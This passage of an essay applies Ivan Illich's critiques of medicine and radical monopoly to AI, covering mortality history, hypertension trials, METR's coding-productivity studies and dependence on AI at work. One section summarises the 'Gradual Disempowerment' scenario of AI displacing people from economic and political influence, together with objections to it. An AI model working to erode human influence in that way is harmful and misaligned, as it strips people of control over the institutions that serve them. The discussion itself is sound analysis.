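An argument by elimination works only if it considers every possible cause. McKeown had little direct evidence about what the poor ate, so he credited nutrition with the effects of any causes he had overlooked or ruled out too quickly. Smaller families and less crowded bedrooms, for example, would also have reduced the spread of tuberculosis.

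### Szreter, death certificates and drains

The historian Simon Szreter attacked the thesis in *The Importance of Social Intervention in Britain's Mortality Decline* (1988). One of his objections concerns the death certificates. In McKeown's tables, between 1848–54 and 1901, deaths from tuberculosis of the lungs fell from about 2,900 to about 1,270 per million, while deaths from bronchitis, pneumonia and influenza rose from about 2,240 to about 2,750. If better food was making people resistant to airborne infection, it's odd that deaths from the other large group of airborne infections rose.

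Victorian doctors had no reliable way to tell these diseases apart, and they may have come to prefer a different label. If the whole rise of 510 per million consisted of tuberculosis deaths under another name, the true fall in tuberculosis would be about 1,120 per million instead of 1,630, or nearly a third smaller. Nobody knows how many deaths doctors relabelled, but an error of this size would seriously weaken a theory that relies so heavily on one disease.

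Szreter credited the fall in death rates to local government. From the 1870s, British towns borrowed heavily to build sewers and waterworks, and they inspected housing and food. He argued that people who had fewer bowel infections could better resist tuberculosis, so sanitation could have reduced even an airborne disease. This explanation weakens McKeown's argument more than Illich's, because Illich credited the environment in general, though he too ranked nutrition first. It also complicates the case against doctors, because many of the officials who pressed for sewers were doctors themselves.

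The economists Cutler and Miller estimated the effect of clean water directly in *The Role of Public Health Improvements in Health Advances* (2005). They compared mortality in thirteen American cities before and after each began to filter and chlorinate its water, which the cities did in different years. They attributed nearly half of the fall in total mortality between 1900 and 1936 to clean water, and about three-quarters of the fall in infant mortality.

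These estimates did not hold up well. *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts to the Decline in Urban Mortality* (2022), by Anderson, Charles and Rees, studied 25 cities from 1900 to 1940 and found errors in the infant death figures that Cutler and Miller had used. It found that filtration reduced infant mortality by roughly a tenth, and that clean water, sewage treatment and rules on milk each explained little of the decline in total mortality. *Was the First Public Health Campaign Successful?* (2019), by the same economists and Olivares, studied the American campaign against tuberculosis. Between 1900 and 1917, requiring doctors to report cases was associated with 6% fewer deaths from tuberculosis of the lungs, and opening a state sanatorium with about 4% fewer.

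The cause of the early decline is therefore less certain than either McKeown or his first critics believed. But none of this work supports the older claim that doctors treating individual patients caused it. Before about 1935, doctors could vaccinate against smallpox, give antitoxin for diphtheria and insulin for diabetes, and operate more safely than earlier surgeons. These treatments mattered greatly to those patients but were too few to lower national death rates very much, so Illich was broadly right about this period.

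### What treatment added after 1935

Illich meant his verdict to also cover the forty years between the first sulfa drugs and *Medical Nemesis*, but it is much weaker for that period.

Sulfa drugs, which Illich calls sulphonamides, were the first medicines that could cure a range of common bacterial infections. They reached American patients in large numbers in 1937. *Modern Medicine and the Twentieth Century Decline in Mortality* (Jayachandran, Lleras-Muney and Smith, 2010) compared diseases that the drugs could treat with diseases that they couldn't, such as tuberculosis. Deaths from the treatable diseases fell faster, whereas general improvements in living conditions should have reduced deaths in both groups together. By 1943 the drugs had reduced deaths of mothers in childbirth by 24 to 36%, deaths from pneumonia by 17 to 32% and deaths from scarlet fever by 52 to 65%.

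The drugs reduced total mortality by only 2 to 3%, which added 0.4 to 0.7 years to life expectancy. But this gain came from one family of cheap drugs in six years, when penicillin had barely come into use, which is a reason not to dismiss it as small, as an admirer of Illich might.

Death rates also understate what vaccines did. Measles had become far less deadly in the United States before a vaccine arrived in 1963, as Illich's figures imply. By then it killed only 400 to 500 Americans a year, but it still infected three or four million, sent about 48,000 to hospital and left about 1,000 with inflammation of the brain. A chart of deaths would show almost no room for improvement because it leaves out the people who survived.

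Other researchers have tried to estimate the contribution of medicine as a whole. One method tracks deaths from causes that timely care should prevent, such as appendicitis or cervical cancer. Mackenbach and colleagues applied it to the Netherlands in *Post-1950 Mortality Trends and Medical Care* (1988). The decline in such deaths between 1950 and 1984 added about three years to the life expectancy of Dutch men and almost four to that of women. This method tends to overstate medicine's contribution, because it attributes the entire fall in deaths from treatable causes to medical care, including any part that better living conditions would have produced anyway.

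In the 1990s, the American physician John Bunker added up the benefits of individual treatments, as measured in trials, across the population. He estimated that medical care accounted for about five of the thirty years by which American life expectancy had risen since 1900, and about half of the seven or so years gained since 1950. McKeown's supporters can cite the first figure and his critics the second, but both may be correct. Medicine contributed little to the long fall in death rates because most of that fall happened before effective treatments were available.

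Illich's verdict is plainly wrong for the period after 1975. *Contribution of Vaccination to Improved Survival and Health* (Shattock et al., 2024) uses statistical models to estimate that the World Health Organization's immunization programme had prevented 154 million deaths since 1974, most of them among children under five. *Explaining the Decrease in U.S. Deaths from Coronary Disease* (Ford et al., 2007) attributes 47% of the fall in coronary deaths between 1980 and 2000 to treatment and 44% to changes in risk factors such as smoking, cholesterol and blood pressure. Such models involve many assumptions, and the exact split could easily be off, but only an enormous error would reduce medicine's share to nothing.

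### The test of high blood pressure

Illich made one checkable claim about a common treatment. He accepted drugs for malignant hypertension, a rare and rapidly fatal form of high blood pressure. He wrote that for the 10 to 20 million other Americans whom doctors wanted to treat, drugs carried a risk of serious harm "far outweighing any proven benefit". He cited only a discussion among hospital staff, published in the American Journal of Medicine in 1965.

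Better evidence already existed. The Veterans Administration, which runs hospitals for former American soldiers, had randomly assigned men with high blood pressure to drugs or a placebo. Doctors regard diastolic pressure, the lower of the two readings, as high from about 90. The first report, from 1967, covered 143 men with diastolic readings of 115 to 129. The placebo group had 27 serious complications and the treated group had 2. The second report, from 1970, covered 380 men with readings of 90 to 114. Over about three years, 56 of the 194 men on placebo had a stroke, heart failure or another serious complication, compared with 22 of the 186 on drugs. Such complications killed 19 men on placebo and 8 on drugs.

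For men with readings above about 105, Illich was wrong on evidence that had been in print for six years. Most of his 10 to 20 million people had readings below 105, where the trial had too few events to settle the question. A careful critic in 1976 could have said that the benefit for them was unproven, but Illich said that the harm outweighed the benefit.

Later trials tested this directly. The Hypertension Detection and Follow-up Program (1979) assigned 10,940 Americans to intensive treatment at special clinics or to their usual doctors. After five years, deaths from all causes were 17% lower in the clinic group, and 20% lower among people who started with readings of 90 to 104. However, the trial had no placebo, and the clinics may have helped their patients in other ways.

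Britain's Medical Research Council compared treatment with a placebo in 17,354 people with diastolic blood pressure of 90 to 109, and reported the results in 1985. Treated patients had 60 strokes and the placebo group had 109. Deaths were almost equal, at 248 and 253. Doctors had to treat about 850 people for a year to prevent one stroke, and many of those people had gout, impotence or tiredness as side effects.

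This is the closest any large trial came to supporting Illich. Most patients with mild hypertension took tablets for years with no benefit they would ever know about, and researchers argued over their treatment for decades. Diao and colleagues, in *Pharmacotherapy for Mild Hypertension* (2012), pooled trials with 8,912 participants and found no clear reduction in deaths, while about 9% of patients stopped treatment because of side effects. Sundström and colleagues obtained more data for *Effects of Blood Pressure Reduction in Mild Hypertension* (2015) and found fewer deaths and strokes. Even the less favourable review does not support the idea that harm far outweighs benefit.

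Treating high blood pressure in general is now known to prevent strokes and deaths. *Blood Pressure Lowering for Prevention of Cardiovascular Disease and Death* (Ettehad et al., 2016) combined 123 trials with 613,815 participants. Each 10-point reduction in systolic pressure, the upper reading, lowered the rate of strokes by 27% and of deaths from all causes by 13%.

Patients could not have discovered for themselves that blood pressure drugs helped them. People with high blood pressure usually feel well, and the drugs of the 1970s often made them feel worse, so patients who went by their own experience would have stopped taking them.

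### Programmers who felt faster

The opposite error is possible with AI, whose help can feel useful when it isn't. METR, an organization that tests the abilities of AI models, found an example in programming. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks that they wanted to do, which took about two hours each. METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. When they could use AI, most used Cursor, a code editor, with Anthropic models that were among the best of early 2025.

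The measure was simple:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

Before they began, the developers predicted that AI would shorten their tasks by 24%, and afterward they thought it had shortened them by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted time savings of close to 40%.

Becker and colleagues did not claim that AI slows programmers down in general. Their developers knew the code very well, the projects were large and had strict standards, and fewer than half of the participants had used Cursor before. The sample was also small, with only sixteen people. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a later re-analysis, estimates what other trials of the same question might have found, using assumptions from medicine and economics about how much trials vary. Under those assumptions, the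 probability that AI slowed developers on average was only 71 to 79%.

The evidence that the developers misjudged AI's effect is stronger than the evidence that it slowed them down. METR estimates that they took between 2% and 39% more time with AI, and the 20% saving they reported is far outside that range. They were well placed to judge, since they were experts who had just done the work and were timing themselves. Their error is a reason for caution about surveys in which people say how much AI helps them, including people who say it has changed their lives.

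### How quickly the result aged

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). With AI, tasks now took the returning developers 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

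METR thinks the real time saving was probably larger, because developers unwilling to work without AI stayed out of the trial or withheld the tasks where AI would have helped most. Lower pay probably also discouraged some people from joining. Some participants ran several AI agents at once or did other work while they waited, so nobody could say exactly how long their tasks had taken. METR describes the data as very weak evidence of how much the benefit had grown.

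It then tried other methods, each with a known bias. For *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), METR used a model to estimate, from 5,305 records of work by seven of its employees, how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. The employees appeared to work between 1.5 and 13 times as fast. METR treats this as a rough upper limit, since people use AI where they expect it to do well, and sometimes for work they would otherwise have skipped. In a sample of one employee's tasks, work that would otherwise have been skipped made up about 47% of the total time the tasks would have taken without AI. Time spent on other work reduces the overall gain further. If a researcher spends four hours coding and four in meetings, and AI makes only the coding four times as productive, the whole day is 2.5 times as productive.

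People notice some of this when asked the right question. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The typical respondent said they worked three times as fast with AI but produced only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have learned to correct for their enthusiasm, or may have overcorrected.

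Counting output avoids the problem of memory, but it has others. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used a standard economic model to convert this into research output. If researchers spent half their time on code before AI, and nothing else they do has become faster, the formula is

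gain in output = (gain in code)^(share of time spent on code) = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The extra code may be wordier or less useful than the old code, so Kwa prefers an estimate of about 2.5. If AI roughly doubled the number of lines needed for the same job, the gain would be closer to 2. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the analysis.

More code also doesn't guarantee more finished software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but output did not rise as much. With AI agents, colleagues took longer to review each change and sent more changes back for correction. Individual programmers could therefore be right that they had become faster, even though their company gained much less.

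The most recent evidence still points to large gains. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly.

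A critic who quoted the 2025 trial today as proof that AI slows experts down would repeat Illich's mistake with medicine. The trial was sound, and its result may well have been true of those developers and tools, but it did not test tools that came later. Illich's verdict on doctors was roughly correct for 1930 and badly wrong by the time his readers reached old age, whereas the trial's result was doubtful within a year. Any estimate of the benefit or harm of AI help therefore needs a date and the name of the model. For instance, the conversations with Claude that researchers rated for distortion all come from one week in December 2025.

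The reverse mistake is to assume that every improvement in the models reaches the people who use them. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) tested this on one task. Participants were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. A task with a clear score suits AI well, so the gain on messier work may be smaller. Because every participant in the pilot had an AI model, it can't show how far ahead either group was of a person working alone.

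## Checking whether doing without AI is still practical

A programmer who works twice as fast with AI may still want to do some of her work without it. Her employer, her clients and the competitors they could hire instead largely determine whether she can. If they leave her no practical way to work without AI, she faces what Illich called a radical monopoly.

### Cars and funerals

Illich wrote in *Medical Nemesis* that ordinary monopolies corner the market, while radical ones "disable people from doing or making things on their own". He illustrated the difference in *Tools for Conviviality* (1973). If Coca-Cola took over Nicaragua's soft-drink market, a thirsty person could still drink water or beer, but cars in Los Angeles had made it nearly impossible to get about on foot or by bicycle. Competition among car makers might lead to better and cheaper cars, but someone who wanted to walk to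 work would still face the same motorway.

The process often begins with individually sensible choices. Suppose a family lives twenty minutes' walk from a shop and buys a car to get there in five. Once most of their neighbours have cars too, the shop closes and a supermarket opens on the ring road, a hundred minutes away on foot. Then the council bans pedestrians from the ring road for their own safety. A neighbour without a car can no longer buy food unaided, although nobody set out to harm her. Illich observed that many more people oppose cars than oppose driving them, because each driver thinks that one more car makes no difference.

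Burial in Mexico changed in a different order, with funeral homes changing the conditions for burial before they gained most of their customers. Illich wrote that a generation earlier, families had handled almost everything themselves and needed professionals only to open the grave and bless the body. The first funeral homes struggled to find clients, but in the 1960s they gained control of new cemeteries and began to sell packages that included the casket, the church service and embalming. By the time Illich was writing, legislators were making the undertaker's services compulsory.

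Laws can also forbid people from doing things unaided. Center for Stateless Society's *The Thought of Ivan Illich* gives the example of building codes that stop people from putting up their own houses from cheap parts, though such codes also prevent some collapses. People can be compelled without a law, too. Illich thought discrimination against people who hadn't attended school did more than truancy laws to make school unavoidable.

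### Four questions

To find out whether AI has reached this point in some area of life, one can ask:

1. Can people still do the task without AI at a tolerable cost?
2. Who or what raised that cost?
3. Do any rules or employers require AI?
4. Do the people and places that supported the old way still exist?

The second question is there because a person can fall behind others without losing anything. While the shop was still open, the neighbour who walked took twenty minutes and the drivers took five, but her walk was no longer than before. She lost something when the shop moved:

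cost imposed on the non-user = cost of doing without now − cost before the tool spread

Before the pedestrian ban, that was 100 − 20 = 80 minutes each way. The fifteen minutes drivers saved on the old trip should not be counted.

These are harder to separate in paid work. A programmer without AI may still do a job in the twenty hours it has always taken her, but if a rival with AI does it in two, the client may refuse to pay for more than two. She then can't make a living from the work, even though it has become no harder to do.

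### Programmers who would rather not

In METR's second trial of AI coding tools, between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. One developer completed none of the tasks that METR assigned to be done without AI.

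This is good evidence that participants were reluctant to work without AI, but only weak evidence that they couldn't. The typical participant had ten years' experience, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have contributed to the reluctance. People who have grown used to AI can still work without it if the resources they need to do so are still available.

Employers are doing more to make working without AI impractical. IT Brew's *Most companies are requiring employees to use AI* (2026) cites a survey of 1,295 companies in which 58% required some of their employees to use it. The survey came from AI Resume Builder, a vendor, and "some" could mean very few. Barth (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Google now considers AI use when it reviews software engineers, that Meta tracks how much code its engineers produce with AI, and that some firms reject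 applicants who can't show they are fluent with it. Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report on workplaces that require staff to spend a certain amount of time on AI platforms or use a certain number of tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. A requirement to learn about AI is much milder, because a person can take a course and then go on working as before. One example is the company in Royle (2026), *$3 billion Remote CEO told every employee to take a five-hour AI course*, which linked its performance reviews to the course.

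A quota for AI use is also evidence that people can still do the job without it. Offices don't need to set a minimum for electricity use, since nobody there could work without it. Gallup found that only 26% of American workers used AI at least a few times a week at the end of 2025, which helps explain why some managers felt they had to require it.

Some managers now discourage AI use. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a chief executive who banned AI-written internal messages after receiving too many of them. It also reports experiments in which supervisors trusted an employee's report 68% of the time if the employee had not used AI and 24% if the employee had. Employees may therefore be penalized whether or not they use AI.

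In the United States, a few workers have won the right to refuse to use AI at work. Religion Clause's *Will Next Battles for Religious Accommodation Be Objections To AI?* (2026) describes Erin Maus, a software engineer and Unitarian Universalist whose employer exempted her in May 2026. The University of Kentucky later exempted David Durman, a research administrator and humanist. According to Tom's Hardware's *Man granted first-of-its-kind religious exemption against mandatory AI use at work*, he regards thinking through his own work as part of becoming a moral person. Both relied on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which requires employers to accommodate religious practice. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Religious Objections at Work Emerge as New Employer Concern*, a former head of the agency that enforces the law says the law can protect people with no religion, as well as beliefs held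 by only one person.

This protection may weaken as AI improves. Since a 2023 Supreme Court ruling, an employer who refuses an exemption must show that granting it would bring "substantial increased costs", according to the Office of Congressional Workplace Rights' *Religious Accommodations Brown Bag Outline* (2026). No employer could show that if AI saved an employee half an hour a week, but many could if it tripled her output. Employees would then lose the exemption in the jobs where AI had become hardest to do without. The law also doesn't protect someone who objects only because she enjoys writing code.

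### Where programmers used to ask

Programmers without AI have long depended on strangers to answer their questions in public, above all on the website Stack Overflow. PPC Land (2026) reports that Stack Overflow users posted 207,204 questions in March 2014, the most in any month, and 1,442 in July 2026.

AI didn't start this decline, and many newcomers had found the site hostile for years. Poleg, in *Questions Humans Still Ask*, warns against attributing even the later part to AI alone, because moderators also went on strike and policies changed in 2023. From 2016 to 2022, the annual number of questions fell by about 8% a year, from 2.18 million to 1.34 million, but over the next three years it fell by about 57% a year, to 109,000. At the earlier pace, it would have been about a million in 2025. It is hard to think of anything but AI that could explain most of that difference.

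The site has lost most of its novel questions too, although at first people seemed to be taking only the easy ones elsewhere. Knowledge at Wharton describes research which found that common questions accounted for most of the early drop, and that novel ones made up 40.9% of posts seven months after ChatGPT's launch, the highest share in 2020–23. At that share, the site was getting very roughly 27,000 novel questions a month in 2023. Even if every question in July 2026 was novel, the monthly number of novel questions had fallen by about 95%.

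The roughly 36 million old answers are still available, so a programmer with an old problem has lost little. A programmer who has trouble with a tool released this year may be able to get help only from an AI model or a colleague. Beginners who work alone lose the most because they have no colleagues to ask.

Judged by the four questions, AI is becoming a radical monopoly in programming. People can still write software by hand as well as they ever could, but employers have begun to penalize it, and nearly everyone has left the most important public meeting place for programmers.

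### Taking the tool away

Bans and outages test dependence more directly. At the end of March 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered restrictions that led OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks. Economists compared Italian users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and publish code, with users elsewhere.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that Italians published fewer software releases in the first two business days after Italy's ChatGPT ban, then as many as before. It also found that more people in Italy used tools for evading censorship, so some of the recovery may have come from programmers who had regained access to ChatGPT.

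Later studies of the same ban disagree about whose work suffered. *Beyond Code* (2025) found that novices' productivity fell by 15.2%, while intermediate and advanced users showed no significant change. The novices hadn't fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT came back, perhaps because the ban had disrupted their habits, or perhaps because something other than the loss of ChatGPT was holding them back. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) found almost the reverse, that less experienced users briefly produced more and better code and experienced users did less on routine tasks. However, it counted everyone who had joined GitHub since 2017 as less experienced, which could include people with six years' practice. Together, the studies don't establish that beginners depended on ChatGPT.

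ChatGPT was also only four months old at the time. Employers did not yet assume its use when setting deadlines or hiring, and Stack Overflow still had tens of thousands of new questions a month. A radical monopoly could hardly have existed that early, so the ban only tested whether people had formed a habit.

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed at the same time (Schoon, 2026, *It's not just you; ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down*). *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German article, reports that Claude was disrupted for just under three hours and that programmers couldn't switch to the obvious alternatives. Competition ought to prevent this kind of failure. But most people can put off a task for three hours, and neither article measures how much work anyone lost.

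Even a long outage would be an imperfect test. It could exaggerate dependence, because people have no time to prepare. It could also understate the pressure on someone who gives up AI by choice, because in an outage all her colleagues slow down too and deadlines get pushed back. To measure that pressure, an employer could let randomly chosen volunteers work without AI for several months and track their workload, pay and reviews.

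### Help lines and interpreters

Only the company can refund a customer with a billing problem, so without AI she has to talk to an employee. The company alone decides how hard that is. If it keeps the telephone line but cuts staff until callers wait for an hour, most will give up and use the chatbot. Anyone checking whether customers can still do without the chatbot should therefore measure how long it takes to reach a person with the authority to fix the problem.

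Companies can reverse a decision to replace staff with AI. Klarna, a Swedish payments firm, announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 its chief executive said that the emphasis on cost had reduced quality, and Klarna began recruiting human agents again so that customers could always reach a person. One firm's mistake is a nuisance, because its customers can go elsewhere. It would be much worse if every bank had dismissed its agents and nobody still knew how to do the job.

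AI translation of sign language could produce a similar result with higher stakes. Seron and Fynes (2026), in *Normativity and Productivism*, argue that such tools are very likely to become a radical monopoly when institutions use them to replace interpreters and hearing people who learn to sign. Signers convey meaning with the face, gaze, rhythm and the space around the body, and an animated avatar may lose much of this even if it gets each sign right. One cause is that a popular British training dataset consists of hearing interpreters signing formally for broadcasts, whereas an older dataset contains informal conversations from different regions. Seron and Fynes fear that Deaf people will simplify their signing until the software can follow it, and that hearing people will feel excused from learning to sign.

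The mechanism is plausible, but the essay is theoretical and includes no data on Deaf users or interpreters' work. It calls for Deaf-led research into how people use the tools. Useful evidence would include the number of interpreter bookings, waiting times and fees before and after a hospital or council adopts an avatar.

The closest match to Illich's walker is a doctor or shop assistant who can sign, rather than an interpreter, since interpreting is itself a professional service. But a Deaf patient needs an interpreter to understand a diagnosis today. A signing avatar that announces platform changes at a railway station that never had an interpreter helps Deaf passengers without taking anything away. But if a hospital cancels its interpreters because it has bought the same software, a patient who can't follow the avatar has nobody to ask.

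Seron and Fynes themselves offer a counterexample. The app Be My Eyes began by connecting blind people with sighted volunteers, then added AI and kept the volunteers, so users can choose either. The decision to keep the old service made the difference, and the quality of the AI had little to do with it.

### A society that no longer needs people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this kind of argument to society as a whole. While Illich worried about people becoming dependent on an institution, they worry that institutions will no longer need people.

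"Gradual Disempowerment" starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want for two reasons. People influence them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and these systems need human work and thought to function. For example, American workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and that income lets them decide, as consumers, what the economy produces. If AI does most of the work, the second source of influence disappears and the first weakens. A government funded by taxes on AI companies, for instance, has less reason to please citizens who pay no taxes.

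Competition is enough to cause this, even if every AI model does what its owner asks. A firm that insists on human approval of each decision will lose business to a faster one that doesn't. People will also stop preparing for work they expect AI to take over. If students avoid accountancy and firms stop training juniors, there will be fewer accountants to fall back on, even if the AI turns out worse than expected. Losses in one area then spread to others, as when companies use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. People might grow richer for a time while their share of influence shrank. In the worst case, they would be unable to afford land, energy or food, and Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction.

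Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this scenario contains only feedback that makes things worse. People notice what is happening to them, form movements, strike and vote for restrictions, and their conflicts could slow, reverse or redirect the spread of AI. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a new technology opening a door that people can choose whether to go through. One answer, from Kulveit and colleagues, is that those who hold back will lose out to those who don't. But this assumes that no authority can bind all the competitors at once, and governments have sometimes done so, as with child labour. Jedlička shows that the outcome is less certain than a simple extrapolation suggests, though not that resistance would be strong enough or come in time.

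The argument also depends on whether institutions look after people because they need their work. The historical evidence is mixed. Plantation owners needed slaves' work but gave them no say. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they have great influence in many democracies because they vote. Norway's government has received enormous sums from oil and still answers to its citizens, who had a firmly established democracy before anyone found the oil. The last two cases suggest that political rights can outlast economic usefulness if people have the rights first. They are not conclusive, because no state has ever been able to do without the work of most of its population. The scenario is worth taking seriously, but nobody has the evidence to give it a reliable probability.

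### Literacy and electricity

An adult who can't read has a much harder life in a literate society than in one where hardly anybody reads. Employers require literacy, offices send forms, and the people who used to memorize and deliver messages are gone. Literacy and electricity both meet all four conditions for a radical monopoly, but very few people would give up either.

In *The Right to Useful Unemployment*, Illich (1979) called it a general rule that radical monopoly "inevitably" destroys what people make and do for their own use. Literacy is a strong objection to that rule, because it displaced some memory skills but enabled people to learn alone, write to their families and check what officials told them. Illich also accepted some things that people can't easily avoid. The Center for a Stateless Society quotes his approval of sewers and drinking water, which people use without anyone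 having to persuade them.

Dependence on a tool becomes a harm only when the tool doesn't meet some people's needs and they have no workable alternative and no power to get the failure fixed. Depending on literacy is fairly safe because nobody can take it away from a person who has learned to read. Electricity is riskier because a supplier can cut it off, so many countries regulate prices, require companies to supply households, and expect hospitals to have generators. Where those protections fail, dependence on electricity can be deadly.

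By the same standard, the Deaf patient whose hospital has dismissed its interpreters suffers a social harm, and so does a customer with an unusual problem that no chatbot can solve and no employee will listen to. The programmer who has to use AI to keep a job is a less clear case. If the tools work and she can change employers, she has still lost a way of working that she loved, as many skilled weavers did. But if every such loss automatically counted as iatrogenic harm, every successful invention would be harmful. The case for calling her loss iatrogenic is stronger if the AI does her work badly and she is still not allowed to do it herself.

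### Competition, downloads and the right to a person

Competition between AI companies can't help someone who wants to use none of them, though it can lower prices, improve answers and protect customers from a single bad supplier. Illich thought that consumer protection could even deepen a radical monopoly, because safer cars and wider roads gave people more reason to drive and left walkers worse off. He had no more faith in public ownership, arguing that a government that provides a service free can treat those who decline it as saboteurs.

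People who download a model and run it on their own machines can keep working when ChatGPT and Claude are both down, and no company can raise the price of their copy, change its behaviour or withdraw it. In this respect a downloaded model is more like literacy than electricity, although its owner still needs a computer and the skill to run it. It doesn't help an employee whose deadline assumes that everyone uses an AI model.

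A legal right to deal with a human being addresses the monopoly because it keeps an alternative to AI available. European data protection law already entitles people to human intervention in many important decisions made wholly by computer. Spain went further in December 2025 with a law that requires large companies to let customers speak to a person on request. These rights are weak if the person has no authority to change the computer's decisions or approves them without reading them.

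The right to an interpreter is also useful only if enough interpreters are available. Interpreters need years of training. If hospitals stop booking them, the experienced ones will find other work and the courses will close, so a patient who later insists on an interpreter will face a very long wait. A government that wants to keep the choice open has to keep paying for interpreters even while the software seems to make them unnecessary.

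## Asking who defines the need: medicalization and the professions

A Deaf patient needs an interpreter whether or not anyone tells her so. But Illich thought that the people paid to meet many modern needs had first persuaded everyone else that the needs existed. If he was right, heavy use of a service is poor evidence that it does good, because the service created part of the demand.

### Naming, certifying and reserving

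In *The Right to Useful Unemployment*, Illich writes that merchants sell what they have in stock and guilds vouch for their members' work, but professionals "tell you what you need". He had already attacked the professions in *Disabling Professions* (1977), written with several others, including the American community organizer John McKnight. McKnight argued that service professions treat a need as a deficiency inside the client, then present themselves as the remedy, rather than the client's friends or political change.

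Illich argues that a profession begins by naming a condition. *Medical Nemesis* describes how medicine discovers a new category of disease and then ascribes it to particular people. One of its examples is old age, which earlier societies saw as a doubtful privilege or a pitiful ending but never as a disease, while modern patients increasingly expect someone to cure it.

The profession then certifies who has the condition. A doctor's signature can excuse a man from work or military service, and it can also let others lock him up or refuse him a job. Illich traces compulsory certificates to 1766, when Empress Maria Theresa asked her court physician to certify that suspects were fit to undergo torture.

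Finally, the profession reserves the remedy for itself. Illich complains that a non-lawyer who devises a do-it-yourself divorce kit is practising law without a licence, and that the bar can expel a lawyer who devises one. He also complains that governments put drugs and tests on prescription once these had become cheap and predictable enough to use without a doctor.

Illich gives too little attention to the reasons for such rules. *Medical Nemesis* itself reports that indiscriminate use of the antibiotic chloramphenicol in Mexico bred a resistant strain of typhoid, which then spread to other countries. Doctors had prescribed some of the chloramphenicol, so they were not a reliable safeguard. But it is hard to justify unrestricted sale of a drug that can harm people who never took it.

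His best evidence that doctors tend to find what they look for is an experiment from 1934. Of 1,000 eleven-year-olds in New York schools, 61% had already lost their tonsils. Doctors examined the other 390 and recommended the operation for 45% of them. A second group of doctors examined the children whom the first group had passed as healthy, and recommended it for 46%. A third group chose a similar share of the remainder, which left 65 children:

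390 × 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 65

If the first doctors had picked out the diseased tonsils, the later ones should have found very few. They seem instead to have expected that nearly half of any group would need surgery. The clinic was free, so fees can't explain the result. Still, this evidence covers one operation in one period, and surgeons have since become far more reluctant to remove tonsils.

### What sociologists added

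Metzl and Herzig (2007), writing in The Lancet, call *Medical Nemesis* "perhaps the most influential definition of medicalisation ever written". Sociologists had begun to study medicalization some years before the book appeared, and they found that doctors were often not driving it.

Zola (1972), in *The Medicalizing of Society*, argued that medicine was "nudging aside" religion and law as the authority on how to live. Medieval Christians had asked whether an act was sinful, their descendants asked whether it was lawful, and modern people increasingly asked whether it was healthy. Zola admitted that he could not prove much of this in the traditional sense. He also rejected talk of professional imperialism, because it suggested that the trouble came from bad people who could be replaced. He blamed a complicated, bureaucratic society that relied, somewhat reluctantly, on experts for more and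 more of its decisions.

In an article published the same year, Zola listed four ways in which medicine extends its reach:

- Doctors treat more of a patient's life, such as diet and marriage, as relevant to their work.
- They keep exclusive control of certain procedures, such as surgery and prescribing.
- They have privileged access to private subjects, such as sex and addiction.
- People use ideas of health and illness to judge ordinary life, even where no doctor is involved.

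Only the control of procedures plainly requires a licence, so a helper without one could still extend its reach in the other three.

Peter Conrad found firmer evidence for the idea by studying particular conditions. In *The Medicalization of Society* (2007), he calls Illich's phrase "medical imperialism" catchy but misleading. Alcoholics Anonymous, for example, did most to establish alcoholism as a disease, and doctors were late to accept the idea. The Vietnam veterans' movement helped to establish post-traumatic stress disorder. Categories can also shrink or disappear. Doctors no longer treat masturbation as a disease, as they did in the nineteenth century, and psychiatrists stopped classifying homosexuality as one in the 1970s.

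Conrad uses "medicalization" for any process by which people come to define and treat a problem as medical, even when they are right to do so, as with epilepsy. So to show harm, a critic has to show not only that a problem was medicalized but also that the people concerned would have been better off without the diagnosis.

### ADHD moves into adulthood

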